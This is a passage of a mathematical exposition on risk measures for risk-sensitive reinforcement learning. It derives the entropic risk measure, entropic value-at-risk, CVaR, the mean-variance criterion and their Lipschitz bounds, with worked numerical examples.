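At a = 5 the approximation already fails, because it puts the value of the coin below its worst outcome. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (Liang and Luo, 2022) gives the expansion with an error of order a². That error comes mainly from skewness. A 10% chance of winning 1 has mean 0.1 and variance 0.09, and so does a gamble that pays 0.2 with probability 90% and loses 0.8 otherwise. At a = 1 the approximation is 0.055 for both, but the exact values are 0.065 for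 the first and 0.041 for the second.

For normally distributed rewards the approximation is exact. If X has mean μ and variance σ², then E[e^{−aX}] = e^{−aμ + a²σ²/2}, and the value is μ − aσ²/2 at every a. This value is finite because a normal distribution has thin tails. If the probability of a large loss shrinks more slowly than exponentially, E[e^{−aX}] is infinite and the value is minus infinity for every a > 0, even if typical outcomes are mild.

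As a grows, the value falls towards the worst outcome, x_min. If x_min has probability p, then M is at least p e^{−a x_min}, so the value lies between x_min and x_min + (1/a) log(1/p). For the coin, the value is about (log 2)/a above the worst outcome, which is 0.069 at a = 10.

The bound also shows when a rare disaster starts to matter. For a one-in-a-million event, log(1/p) is about 13.8, so the event has little effect when a times the loss is well below 13.8 and dominates when it is well above. Suppose a = 1 and the reward is 0 except for a one-in-a-million chance of a loss. The entropic value is −0.022 for a loss of 10 and −6.19 for a loss of 20. Doubling the loss doubles its effect on the mean but multiplies its effect on the entropic value by about 280. Whether this is prudent or a defect depends on how accurately anyone can estimate a probability of one in a million. The same exponential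 growth determines the size of the Lipschitz constants.

### The relative-entropy penalty and the tilted probabilities

The name "entropic" comes from the dual form. In the general dual, the penalty function is φ(y) = sup over t of (u(t) − ty). For exponential utility the best t satisfies e^{−at} = y, so t = −(log y)/a, and substitution gives

φ(y) = (1 − y + y log y)/a.

The density ratio Z = dQ/dP has average 1 under P, so the terms 1 − Z average to zero. What remains is E[Z log Z]/a. The quantity E[Z log Z] is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which equals the average of log(dQ/dP) under Q. It is zero if Q = P and positive otherwise. Therefore

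−(1/a) log E[e^{−aX}] = min over Q of ( E_Q[X] + (1/a) KL(Q‖P) ).

The best Q has density ratio u′(X − b) at the best b, and this works out to

dQ*/dP = e^{−aX}/E[e^{−aX}].

Tilting the distribution multiplies each outcome's probability by e^{−a × reward} and rescales the results to add up to 1. Actuaries call the tilted distribution the Esscher transform.

A direct proof needs no general theory. Taking the logarithm of the density ratio and solving for X gives X = −(1/a) log M − (1/a) log(dQ*/dP). Averaging this under any Q and adding the penalty yields

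E_Q[X] + (1/a) KL(Q‖P) = −(1/a) log M + (1/a) KL(Q‖Q*).

The dual minimizes the left side, which exceeds the entropic value by exactly (1/a) KL(Q‖Q*). This gap is never negative and is zero only at Q = Q*, so Q* is the unique minimizer. For any other Q, the gap is the error from using it in place of Q*.

For the coin at a = 1, the tilted probability of heads is 0.368/1.368 ≈ 0.269. The average reward under Q* is 0.269 and the penalty is 0.111, for a total of 0.380. At a = 2, the tilted probability of heads is only 0.119 and the penalty is 0.164, for a total of 0.283. A normal reward stays normal after tilting, with the same variance and its mean shifted down from μ to μ − aσ². The penalty adds back half of that shift, aσ²/2, so the value is μ − aσ²/2.

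Laeven and Stadje (2011), in *Entropy Coherent and Entropy Convex Measures of Risk*, interpret 1/a as the degree of trust an agent puts in P. As 1/a grows, the penalty on departures from P increases, and in the limit the agent uses the mean under P. When 1/a shrinks to zero, the agent trusts P only about which outcomes are impossible and prepares for the worst of the rest.

### Independent gambles add up

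If X and Y are independent, the average of e^{−a(X+Y)} is the average of e^{−aX} times the average of e^{−aY}. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the entropic value of X + Y is the value of X plus the value of Y. Ten independent coins at a = 1 are worth 3.80, ten times the value of one. Other OCEs are generally not additive in this way. Under u(t) = log(1 + t), one coin is worth 0.387 and two independent coins are worth 0.760, less than twice as much.

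The values of two bets may not add if the bets are dependent. At a = 1, a double stake on a single coin, which pays 2 or 0, is worth 0.566, less than the 0.760 for single stakes on two separate coins. Betting on both sides of the same coin always pays 1, so it is worth 1.

Additivity extends cash invariance from sure amounts to independent random ones. If an agent already holds a risk W that is independent of X, adding X is worth the same to it as X alone. The agent can therefore ignore any risk that is independent of its decision, which is a great simplification when it faces many separate decisions. Among sensible objectives, only the entropic risk measure, the mean and certain blends of entropic measures have this property.

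This property can also make an agent refuse bets unreasonably. An agent with a = 0.01 values an even bet to win 11 or lose 10 at about −0.05 and refuses it. By additivity, it values a million independent plays at about −50,000 and refuses those too. Yet the average total gain is 500,000, with a standard deviation of 10,500, and the chance of an overall loss is less than one in 10^400. The refusal comes from the tilted probabilities, which give each play a 55% chance of a loss no matter how many plays there are. The example is a sharper form of Rabin's paradox, and it is the strongest reason to doubt that a single fixed a should govern both small and large decisions.

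### Why only the exponential?

Several convenient properties of the certainty equivalent hold only when the utility function u is linear or exponential. The oldest example in insurance is Gerber's result that the plain certainty equivalent is cash-invariant only in these two cases. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) contains the companion result that, among utility functions defined on all positive and negative amounts, the same two are the only ones with a concave certainty equivalent, which means that diversification never hurts. This result does not cover the square root, which is undefined below zero and has a concave certainty equivalent on nonnegative gambles.

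Laeven and Stadje extend the cash-invariance result to agents that do not rely on a single model. Suppose an agent computes the expected utility of X under each model in a candidate set, takes the lowest, and converts it back into a sure amount. Under technical conditions, this amount is cash-invariant only if u is linear or exponential. With exponential u, it is the lowest of the entropic values across the candidate models.

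The entropic measure also gives a gamble the same value whether it is evaluated all at once or in stages, as information arrives. Take the gamble that pays 10 if a coin lands heads and otherwise leads to a second toss for 1 or 0. To evaluate it in stages, we first replace the second toss by its own value v, then evaluate what is left. Since e^{−av} equals the conditional average of e^{−aX}, averaging over the first toss gives E[e^{−aX}] again. At a = 1 both methods give 1.073. The OCE with u(t) = log(1 + t) lacks this property, giving 1.632 all at once and 1.698 in stages.

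The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls this the tower property. Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that, under mild conditions, the entropic measures and their limits are the only valuations that have this property and depend only on the distribution of the reward. This is why the entropic measure is the only non-linear OCE whose static and recursive objectives coincide (without discounting), and why it has an exponential form of the Bellman equation.

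### Monotone additive statistics

Additivity does not single out one value of a. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) consider rules that assign a number to each bounded gamble, give a sure amount its own value, add up over independent gambles, and never rank one gamble below another if it has at least as high a chance of exceeding every threshold. *Monotone Additive Statistics* shows that every such rule must be a weighted average of entropic measures over different values of a. The weights can fall on positive a, negative a, a = 0 (the mean), and the two extremes (the worst and best outcomes).

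Half the entropic value at a = 1 plus half the value at a = 2 is such a rule, and it gives the coin a value of 0.331. But this blend violates the independence axiom. Additivity alone leaves blends of entropic measures, and by Gerber's result, adding the independence axiom leaves only the entropic measures with a single a.

Some blends satisfy a weaker condition called betweenness, which requires only that a random choice between two equally good gambles be as good as either. Mu and colleagues offer a class of preferences of this kind that can be averse to some risks and attracted to others. One member of the class assigns X the value

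(1/3) log( E[e^{X}] / E[e^{−2X}] ).

This values the coin at 0.395, below its mean, and a 1% chance of winning 50 at about 15.1, far above its mean of 0.5. Such an agent would pay to avoid ordinary risks but greatly overpay for lottery tickets, and unrelated gambles would never affect either decision.

All of this depends on the gambles having thin tails. In *Monotone Additive Statistics on Heavy-Tailed Convolution Semigroups*, Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2019) consider the larger set of all distributions for which the average of |X|^p is finite, for some fixed p of at least 1. On this set, the only monotone additive rules are multiples of the mean. The entropic measure is excluded because a rule must give every gamble a finite value, and some of these gambles have infinite exponential averages.

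Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, replaces the monotonicity condition with risk aversion, so that spreading out the outcomes never raises the value. If p is at least 2, the possible values are the mean minus a non-negative multiple of the variance. If p is less than 2, only the mean is left, because the larger set includes gambles with infinite variance. Cutting off the extreme outcomes of such a gamble gives less spread-out gambles with arbitrarily large variances. Risk aversion means the original gamble can't have a higher value than any of these, so a penalty proportional to the variance would push its value below every finite number.

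Learning agents usually have bounded rewards, so the entropic measure is safe for them. The heavy-tailed results are a reason for caution in finance and insurance, where large losses can be much more common than an exponential tail allows.

### The units of a

If the coin pays 1 dollar or nothing and a = 1, the agent values it at 0.380 dollars. If we write the payoff as 100 cents and keep a = 1, the value drops to 0.69 cents, less than a fiftieth of what it was, even though the gamble is the same.

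The formula explains this. Multiplying the reward by k > 0 gives

−(1/a) log E[e^{−akX}] = k × ( −(1/(ka)) log E[e^{−(ka)X}] ).

Multiplying rewards by k at fixed a therefore has the same effect on choices as keeping the rewards and multiplying the risk aversion a by k. The exponent aX must be a pure number, so a has units of 1/reward, and a = 1 for rewards in dollars becomes a = 0.01 for rewards in cents. With a = 0.01, the coin that pays 100 cents is worth 38.0 cents, the same value as in dollars. The agent's behavior depends on the product of a and the size of the stakes, for instance aR for rewards in an interval of width R.

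Marthe and colleagues call the parameter hard to interpret and add that the lack of positive homogeneity causes trouble when people change currencies or units. They note that this is less of a problem in Markov decision processes, where rewards are usually normalized. But if a designer normalizes rewards by dividing them by 100 and leaves a unchanged, the identity shows that the agent becomes a hundred times less risk-averse about the original rewards. Normalization helps when the designer chooses a afterward or converts it along with the rewards.

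To interpret the parameter a, consider a bet with an even chance of winning x or losing x/2. Its entropic value is zero when e^{−ax} + e^{ax/2} = 2, and the positive solution is ax ≈ 0.96. So 1/a is roughly the largest x for which the agent accepts the bet. If a designer wants the agent to accept an even chance of winning 50 or losing 25, but not a much larger bet of this kind, a should be about 0.02.

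Converting a accounts for a change of units, but the entropic risk measure still isn't positively homogeneous, so an agent with a fixed a becomes more cautious per unit as the stakes grow. Whether that is a fault depends on whether positive homogeneity is desirable, and Föllmer and Weber consider it questionable. According to Blier-Wong and colleagues, the mean is the only standard OCE that satisfies both positive homogeneity and their version of the independence axiom.

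### Entropic value-at-risk

One reply to the problem of units is to let the gamble itself determine a. Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced a measure that does this, and it starts from a bound on the probability of a bad result. For any a > 0, the event X ≤ x implies e^{a(x − X)} ≥ 1, so the probability of the event is at most the average of that exponential:

P(X ≤ x) ≤ e^{ax} E[e^{−aX}].

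This is Chernoff's inequality. Setting the right side equal to a chosen level τ and solving for x gives the entropic value plus (log τ)/a, where log τ is negative. The reward falls to this threshold or below with probability at most τ. Every a yields a valid threshold, and the highest one is the most informative. The entropic value-at-risk at level τ is therefore

EVaR_τ(X) = sup over a > 0 of ( −(1/a) log E[e^{−aX}] + (log τ)/a ).

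Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, similarly describes entropic value-at-risk as a supremum of entropic utilities perturbed by the level.

Multiplying the rewards by k divides the best a by k and multiplies the EVaR by k. This scaling, together with the properties EVaR inherits from the entropic measure, makes it coherent. For a normal reward, the best a is √(2 log(1/τ))/σ and the EVaR is μ − σ√(2 log(1/τ)). At τ = 5%, the EVaR is 2.45 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.64 for Value at Risk and 2.06 for CVaR, the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes.

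EVaR is never above CVaR, which is never above Value at Risk. The dual form explains the first of these inequalities. Inserting the relative-entropy formula into the definition turns 1/a into a multiplier on a constraint, and

EVaR_τ(X) = min of E_Q[X] over all Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/τ).

CVaR is a similar minimum, over all Q that raise no probability by more than a factor of 1/τ. Any such Q has log(dQ/dP) ≤ log(1/τ) everywhere, so its relative entropy is also at most log(1/τ). EVaR can't be higher than CVaR because it takes its minimum over a larger set of models that includes all of these Q.

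EVaR can be much easier to compute than CVaR for a sum of many independent parts. If 20 parts have 10 possible values each, calculating CVaR directly means going through up to 10^20 combinations of outcomes. Computing EVaR takes a search over a single number, and the entropic value at each number tried needs only the 200 terms of the parts' separate averages. However, as an estimate of CVaR or Value at Risk, EVaR is only as accurate as Chernoff's inequality, which Marthe and colleagues describe as more accurate for light-tailed distributions.

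EVaR also handles the million bets sensibly. At τ = 5%, a single play to win 11 or lose 10 is worth −10, its worst outcome, because the probability of losing is far above 5%. A million independent plays are worth about 474,000. The agent refuses one play and accepts a million because the best a falls from infinity for one play to about 0.0002 for a million.

Because of this flexibility, EVaR lacks the additivity and the tower property of the entropic measure. It is also not an OCE, because Blier-Wong and colleagues show that the only positively homogeneous standard OCEs are the mean, CVaR, the worst outcome, and mixtures of the mean with either of the other two. An agent that maximizes the EVaR of its total reward can't simply apply EVaR step by step. But the maximizations over policies and over a can be swapped, so the agent can find the best policy for each a with the entropic measure and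 then pick the a with the highest result.

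## Conditional value-at-risk, mean-variance and other special cases

Other choices of u turn the OCE into familiar measures of risk. The table lists the common ones, with the exponential case from the previous section for comparison. A τ-quantile of X is a number q such that P(X < q) ≤ τ ≤ P(X ≤ q). The constants satisfy c > 0, 0 < τ < 1 and 0 ≤ κ₁ < 1 < κ₂.

| Measure | Utility u(t) | OCE | Best b |
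|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | E[X] | any b |
| Entropic | (1 − e^{−at})/a | −(1/a) log E[e^{−aX}] | the OCE itself |
| CVaR | −(1/τ) max(−t, 0) | mean of the worst fraction τ | a τ-quantile |
| Mean-CVaR | κ₁ max(t, 0) − κ₂ max(−t, 0) | κ₁ E[X] + (1 − κ₁) CVaR_τ(X), with τ = (1 − κ₁)/(κ₂ − κ₁) | a τ-quantile |
| Mean-variance | t − ct² up to t = 1/(2c), then 1/(4c) | E[X] − c Var(X), if no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c) | E[X], under the same condition |
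| Worst case | 0 for t ≥ 0, −∞ for t < 0 | the worst outcome | the worst outcome |

### Conditional value-at-risk

Under u(t) = −(1/τ) max(−t, 0), a surplus over b adds nothing and each unit of shortfall costs 1/τ. The expression to maximize is

G(b) = b − (1/τ) E[max(b − X, 0)].

Raising b slightly adds that amount to G directly, but it also increases the shortfall in every scenario where X is below b. The slope of G is therefore 1 − P(X < b)/τ, except at values that X takes with positive probability. G rises while the probability of a shortfall is below τ and falls once it is above τ, so the maximum lies at a τ-quantile of X.

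The maximum of G equals the mean of the worst fraction τ of outcomes. Let q be the τ-quantile of X. The worst fraction consists of all outcomes below q and enough outcomes equal to q to reach τ. Each of these outcomes equals q minus its shortfall, and their mean shortfall is (1/τ) E[max(q − X, 0)], so their mean is G(q).

For the coin at τ = 0.75, the best b is 1. The shortfall is 1 on tails, so the value is 1 − (4/3) × (1/2) = 1/3. The worst 75% of cases contain all of the tails and half of the heads, so their mean is also 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. At τ = 0.5, G reaches its maximum of 0 at every b between 0 and 1. Value at Risk is the largest b that maximizes G, so it is 1 here, while CVaR is 0.

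The counting matters because a common shortcut gives a different number. Xu and colleagues' table of special cases defines CVaR as the average of X given that X is at or below its quantile. For the coin at 0.75, the quantile is 1 and that average is 0.5 instead of 1/3. The shortcut is right only if X falls at or below the quantile with probability exactly τ, or if the quantile is the worst outcome. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states, the next state's value has a discrete distribution, so maximizing over b is the safer definition.

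In the dual form, the penalty function φ(y) is 0 for y between 0 and 1/τ and infinite elsewhere. The agent therefore treats all models that raise no probability by more than a factor of 1/τ as equally credible and ignores the rest. At τ = 0.75, the worst of these models raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3, which again gives the coin a value of 1/3.

In *Convex risk minimization via proximal splitting methods*, Boţ and Hendrich (2013) cite Rockafellar and Uryasev for the formula with b. The formula is useful because a planner can search for b and the decision at the same time. Boţ and Hendrich used it to choose portfolios from 1,000 simulated assets in 10,000 scenarios. A standard linear-programming routine took 506 seconds, their algorithm with b as an extra variable took 174, and a version built on the dual form took 28. The comparison favors the new methods because they stopped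 once they stayed within 1% of the answer that the linear program had already found.

### Adding the mean back

CVaR does not depend on how large the outcomes above the quantile are. At τ = 0.25 the coin has a CVaR of 0, the same as receiving nothing, and it would still be 0 if heads paid a million. Because u is flat for positive t, an agent that maximizes CVaR can pass up gains that have no downside.

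The remedy is to give gains a slope κ₁ between 0 and 1 and losses a slope κ₂ above 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the resulting measure may be more relevant in practice than the better-known ones, since it reflects both the average and the tail. To derive it, write max(X − b, 0) as X − b + max(b − X, 0). Then

b + E[u(X − b)] = κ₁ E[X] + (1 − κ₁) b − (κ₂ − κ₁) E[max(b − X, 0)].

Taking the factor 1 − κ₁ out of the last two terms leaves b − (1/τ) E[max(b − X, 0)], with τ = (1 − κ₁)/(κ₂ − κ₁). This is the function G from the CVaR derivation, so its maximum is CVaR_τ(X), and

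OCE(X) = κ₁ E[X] + (1 − κ₁) CVaR_τ(X).

A designer who chooses a weight κ₁ on the mean and a level τ should set κ₂ = κ₁ + (1 − κ₁)/τ. For κ₁ = 0.4 and τ = 0.75, this gives κ₂ = 1.2, and the coin is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (1/3) = 0.4. With the same κ₁ and τ = 0.25, the coin is worth 0.2, so the agent still takes the free coin.

### The coherent OCEs

Two-slope utilities satisfy u(kt) = k u(t) for every k > 0, which none of the curved ones do. Substituting kb for b in the formula shows that the OCE of kX is k times the OCE of X, so the OCE is positively homogeneous and hence coherent.

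The converse also holds among OCEs that are finite and strongly risk-averse, meaning that u is finite everywhere and u(t) < t except at t = 0. The coherent OCEs in this class are exactly those with slopes 0 ≤ κ₁ < 1 < κ₂, a result Mortensen and Talebi take from a theorem of Ben-Tal and Teboulle. A short proof uses the uniqueness result of Blier-Wong and colleagues. Suppose the OCE of u is positively homogeneous. Then for every k > 0, u(t) and k u(t/k) give the same OCE, so k u(t/k) = u(t + s) − s for some shift s. The left side equals t only at t = 0, and the right side equals t only at t = −s, so s = 0. Therefore u(t) = k u(t/k) for every k > 0, which forces u to be a straight line on each side of zero.

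The strong risk aversion condition excludes the mean from the class, and the finiteness condition excludes the worst outcome and its mixtures with the mean. The dual form of a two-slope OCE is the minimum of E_Q[X] over all models Q whose probabilities are between κ₁ and κ₂ times the original ones, with no further penalty.

### The worst outcome

The most risk-averse utility is 0 for t ≥ 0 and −∞ for t < 0. If b exceeds the worst outcome x_min, the remainder is negative with positive probability, so the expected utility is −∞. Otherwise the remainder contributes nothing, and the total is b. The best choice is therefore b = x_min, and the optimized certainty equivalent equals the worst outcome.

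For the coin, CVaR equals the worst outcome, 0, at every τ up to 0.5, whereas the entropic value approaches 0 only as a goes to infinity.

The worst-case measure ignores probabilities except for whether they are zero. If heads pays 1 and tails pays 0, a coin that lands on heads 999,999 times in a million is worth 0, while one that always lands on heads is worth 1. This jump makes the measure impossible to learn from samples, as a later section explains, and it causes trouble even when all the data are available. Boţ and Hendrich chose portfolios from 106 German and American stocks using 689 weeks of prices. Their algorithm needed at most 1,476 iterations with the flattened quadratic utility, but was still oscillating after 30,000 with the worst-case utility.

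### When the mean-variance formula holds

Take the plain quadratic t − ct² first. Because E[(X − b)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − b)²,

b + E[X − b] − c E[(X − b)²] = E[X] − c Var(X) − c (E[X] − b)².

For the quadratic utility u(t) = t − ct² with c > 0, the OCE is the maximum over b of E[X] − c Var(X) − c(E[X] − b)². The last term vanishes at b = E[X], which leaves the mean-variance criterion that Harry Markowitz introduced for portfolios in 1952. However, a standard OCE requires a utility that never decreases, and this quadratic decreases beyond its peak at t = 1/(2c). The standard version therefore keeps the utility at its peak value, 1/(4c), for all larger t.

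Flattening the curve changes the result for some gambles. The flat curve is never below the quadratic, so the OCE is never below E[X] − c Var(X). Suppose no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c). With b = E[X], every remainder X − b lies where the two curves agree, and

E[u′(X − b)] = E[1 − 2c(X − E[X])] = 1.

This is the condition for the best b, so the OCE equals the formula. If some outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c), the flat curve gives a higher total at b = E[X], so the OCE is above the formula. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004) gives the same condition with θ = 2c. Černý and colleagues prove it through the OCE and extend it to utilities with powers other than the square, for which the best b generally has no simple expression.

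The tables of special cases in the learning papers by Xu et al., Wang et al. and Mortensen et al. pair the flattened utility with the formula E[X] − c Var(X) without stating the condition under which the two match.

Let c = 1, so that u(t) = t − t² up to t = 0.5 and 0.25 beyond it, and let X take the values 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 with probabilities 1/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 3/8. The mean is 1.625 and the variance is 0.672, so the formula gives 0.953. But the top outcome exceeds the mean by 0.875, more than the permitted 0.5. The best b is 1.4:

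| Outcome | Probability | X − b | u(X − b) | u′(X − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | −1.4 | −3.36 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1/8 | −0.4 | −0.56 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 3/8 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 3/8 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last column averages to 1, as it must at the best b. The expected utility of the remainder is −0.3625, so the OCE is 1.4 − 0.3625 = 1.0375.

That gap is modest, but it can be much larger at the scales that occur in reinforcement learning. Mortensen and Talebi use c = 1/2, so the curve is flat from t = 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the value of a state can be as high as 10. If an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 10 or one worth 0, the mean-variance formula gives 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, which is below the worst outcome. The OCE is 0.5, reached at b = 1.

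The condition holds if the rewards lie in an interval of width R and c is at most 1/(2R). Wang and colleagues scale the total reward to between 0 and 1, so the formula holds there for c up to 1/2. A normally distributed reward has no upper limit, so the condition fails for every c. With mean 0, variance 1 and c = 1/2, the formula gives −0.5 but the OCE is about −0.458. The entropic measure at a = 1 gives exactly −0.5, so it is the better choice for getting the mean-variance formula with normal rewards.

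This does not invalidate the theorems in these papers, because their guarantees concern the OCE that u defines. But when the condition fails, the agent learns to maximize a modified form of the mean-variance criterion.

### Why the flat part restores monotonicity

Maccheroni and colleagues show the defect of the original criterion with two gambles on four equally likely states. One pays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other pays 1, 2, 3 and 5. The second is at least as good in every state, but at c = 1 the criterion gives 1.25 for the first and 0.5625 for the second, because the extra unit raises the mean by 0.25 and the variance by 0.9375.

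Differentiating the formula gives the size of this effect. Raising an outcome x of probability p by a small amount changes E[X] − c Var(X) at the rate p(1 − 2c(x − E[X])), which is negative exactly when x exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c). In the 0, 1, 1.5, 2.5 example, the factor 1 − 2c(x − E[X]) is −0.75 for the top outcome, so each small increase in the best payoff lowers the value. The corresponding factor for the OCE is u′(X − b), which is 0 for the top outcome in the table. A nondecreasing utility has no negative slopes, so no outcome can get a negative weight.

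Using the flattened utility is equivalent to letting the agent discard part of the reward. Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean–Variance Portfolio Allocation*, starts from the expected value of the plain quadratic and maximizes it over b and over the non-negative part of the reward that the agent discards before the evaluation. The two maximizations can be done in either order.

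If the agent chooses b first, the result is E[X] − c Var(X), and choosing what to discard then gives the best mean-variance value it can reach by giving up reward. If the agent discards first, it gives up everything above the peak of the quadratic, which makes the curve flat beyond the peak, and choosing b then gives the OCE. The order of the two maximizations does not matter, so the results are equal. In the example, the agent caps the reward at b + 1/(2c) = 1.9, which lowers the top payoff by 0.6. The capped reward has mean 1.4 and variance 0.3625, so its mean-variance value is 1.0375, the OCE found above. In general, the best b is the mean of the capped reward, so it never exceeds the mean of X.

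Maccheroni and colleagues prove that this is the smallest monotone valuation that agrees with the formula wherever the formula is monotone. In their portfolio example, an investor with c = 5 divides wealth between a safe asset that returns 1 and a risky asset that returns between 0.97 and 1.05. Under both criteria, the investor borrows to put 2.083 times their wealth in the risky asset. The table shows the effect of increasing the risky asset's return in its best state, which has probability 0.1.

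| Best-state return | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original criterion | 2.083 | 1.357 | 0.675 | 0.118 | 0.057 |
| Monotone version | 2.083 | 1.838 | 1.838 | 1.838 | 1.838 |

An investor using the original criterion holds less of the asset as it improves. Under the monotone version, the investor also cuts the holding at first, because a smaller holding secures more wealth in the bad states and still does well in the best one. The cuts stop at 1.838, where further gains in the best state no longer count.

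Ignoring those gains can leave the agent indifferent between more and less, although it never prefers less. For example, the OCE gives the same value, 1.625, to the gambles that pay 1, 2, 3 and 4 and 1, 2, 3 and 5. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) proposes a further modification under which more is always strictly better. One way to achieve this in an OCE is to let u keep rising with a small constant slope ζ beyond some point instead of going flat. Raising an outcome of probability p by one unit then adds at least ζp to the value.

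### Well-known measures outside the family

*Convex and coherent risk measures* (Föllmer and Schied, 2008) lists Value at Risk, spectral risk measures, utility-based shortfall risk and the OCE as separate topics. The first three are not OCEs in general.

Value at Risk is not an OCE. Every OCE is concave, so holding half of each of two independent coin bets never has a lower OCE than holding a single bet. Under Value at Risk at level 50%, holding the two halves does have a lower value, as the first section showed.

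A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, and it need not be an OCE. For example, the equal-weight average of CVaR at 0.25 and CVaR at 0.75 is not one. This average is positively homogeneous, so if it were an OCE, it would have to come from a two-slope utility or one of its limiting cases. For a reward that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, a two-slope utility gives the larger of κ₁p and 1 − κ₂(1 − p). The graph of this value against p bends at most once, and the limiting cases have no bends between 0 and 1. The graph of the averaged measure bends twice, at p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, because each CVaR needs its own b. For the fair coin, these are 0 and 1, and an OCE allows only one. Both families include the mean, CVaR and mean-CVaR, but, as Xu and colleagues point out, spectral measures do not cover the entropic or mean-variance cases.

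In reward terms, shortfall risk is the largest sure amount m for which E[u(X − m)] ≥ 0. It treats expected utility as a constraint, whereas the OCE adds expected utility to b and maximizes the sum over b. With the same u, the shortfall value never exceeds the OCE, because setting b = m in the OCE already gives a total of at least m. For example, with u(t) = log(1 + t), the coin has a shortfall value of 0.382 and an OCE of 0.387.

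Changing u cannot always make the OCE match the shortfall measure. With slopes κ₁ and κ₂, the shortfall value of a reward that pays 1 with probability p is κ₁p/(κ₁p + κ₂(1 − p)). The shortfall measure is positively homogeneous, so only a two-slope OCE could match it, but this value is a smooth curve in p that no two-slope OCE can reproduce. With the exponential utility, the two constructions do agree. The remainder at the best b has zero expected utility, so this b is also the largest m that satisfies the constraint, and both constructions give the entropic risk measure.

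## Lipschitz constants: how far the objective can move

An agent usually computes its OCE from estimated probabilities and approximate values for later states, so the result differs from the true OCE. A Lipschitz constant bounds this error. It is the largest ratio of the change in the objective to the change in its input, and it depends on how we measure the change in the input.

If ten equally likely rewards, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, each rise by 0.001, an OCE also rises by exactly 0.001. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 1, its maximum, even though the change is trivial, because none of the old rewards is possible any more. It is a good measure when the error is in the probabilities, as when the estimated chance of a disaster is wrong.

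Below, X and Y are two rewards in the interval [m, m + R].

### If every outcome moves by at most e

Suppose Y differs from X by at most e in every scenario. Then Y never exceeds X + e, and monotonicity and cash invariance give

OCE(Y) ≤ OCE(X + e) = OCE(X) + e.

Exchanging X and Y gives the same bound in the other direction, so the OCE changes by at most e for any utility function and any range.

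Mortensen and Talebi use this argument to show that planning with a recursive OCE converges. If the Bellman recursion is run from two different sets of state values, each pass multiplies the largest gap between them by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 10 falls below 0.01 within 66 passes, for the most cautious OCE as well as for the mean.

The proof uses only monotonicity and cash invariance, so it also covers Value at Risk. Without cash invariance, the bound can fail badly. For example, adding 0.01 to both payoffs of the coin that pays 1 or 0 raises its square-root certainty equivalent from 0.25 to about 0.305, an increase of about 5.5 times the amount added.

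### If outcomes move by d on average

Often a few outcomes move a lot and the rest hardly at all. The Wasserstein distance d between X and Y suits this case. It is the smallest average gap that any pairing of their outcomes can give. For real-valued rewards, d is also the area between the two distribution functions, which give the probability of a reward of at most x. Liang and Luo (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures*, use this second definition and prove a limit on how far the OCE can move.

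Let b be the best budget for X. The same b is available for Y, though it may not be the best one there, so

OCE(X) − OCE(Y) ≤ (b + E[u(X − b)]) − (b + E[u(Y − b)]) = E[u(X − b) − u(Y − b)].

The maximization has disappeared, and what remains is a difference of two expected utilities. Since b lies between m and m + R, both X − b and Y − b lie between −R and R. A concave u is steepest at the left end of that interval, so each pair of outcomes contributes at most u′(−R) times its gap. Averaging over the pairs gives

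OCE(X) − OCE(Y) ≤ u′(−R) × d,

and exchanging X and Y gives the other direction. Call u′(−R) the slope constant. If u has a kink at −R, the slope on its right-hand side is the one that counts.

In the dual form, the least favourable model multiplies the probability of outcome x by u′(x − b), so the slope constant limits how much the agent's pessimism can inflate any probability. Raising one outcome by a tiny amount raises the OCE by that amount times the outcome's reweighted probability.

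In the mean-variance example from the previous section, with c = 1 and payoffs of 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5, the factor on the lowest payoff was 3.8. That is less than two thirds of the slope constant, which is 6 for a range of 2.5 and is the upper bound on this factor.

### If probabilities change by v

Let v be the total variation distance between X and Y. For the coin, estimating the chance of heads as 0.45 instead of 0.5 makes v equal to 0.05. The proof begins with the same inequality,

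OCE(X) − OCE(Y) ≤ E[u(X − b)] − E[u(Y − b)].

Turning the distribution of X into that of Y means moving a total probability of v from some outcomes to others. Moving a unit of probability changes the expected utility by at most the difference between the best and the worst outcome, u(m + R − b) − u(m − b). This is the rise of u over an interval of width R, and a concave function rises most over the leftmost such interval. The leftmost interval comes from the largest budget, b = m + R, and there the rise is u(0) − u(−R) = |u(−R)|. Hence

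OCE(X) − OCE(Y) ≤ v × |u(−R)|.

We call |u(−R)| the probability constant. It has the same units as the reward, while the slope constant has no units. The probability constant is the area under the slope of u between −R and 0. The slope there is between 1 and u′(−R), so the probability constant is between R and R × u′(−R).

Liang and Luo prove a stronger version, in which v is replaced by k, the largest vertical gap between the two distribution functions. k never exceeds v and can be much smaller. In the example with ten rewards, k is 0.1 and v is 1. Integration by parts shows that the difference in expected utility is, up to sign, the integral of the gap between the distribution functions with respect to u. The size of this integral is at most k times the total rise of u, so the constant is again |u(−R)|.

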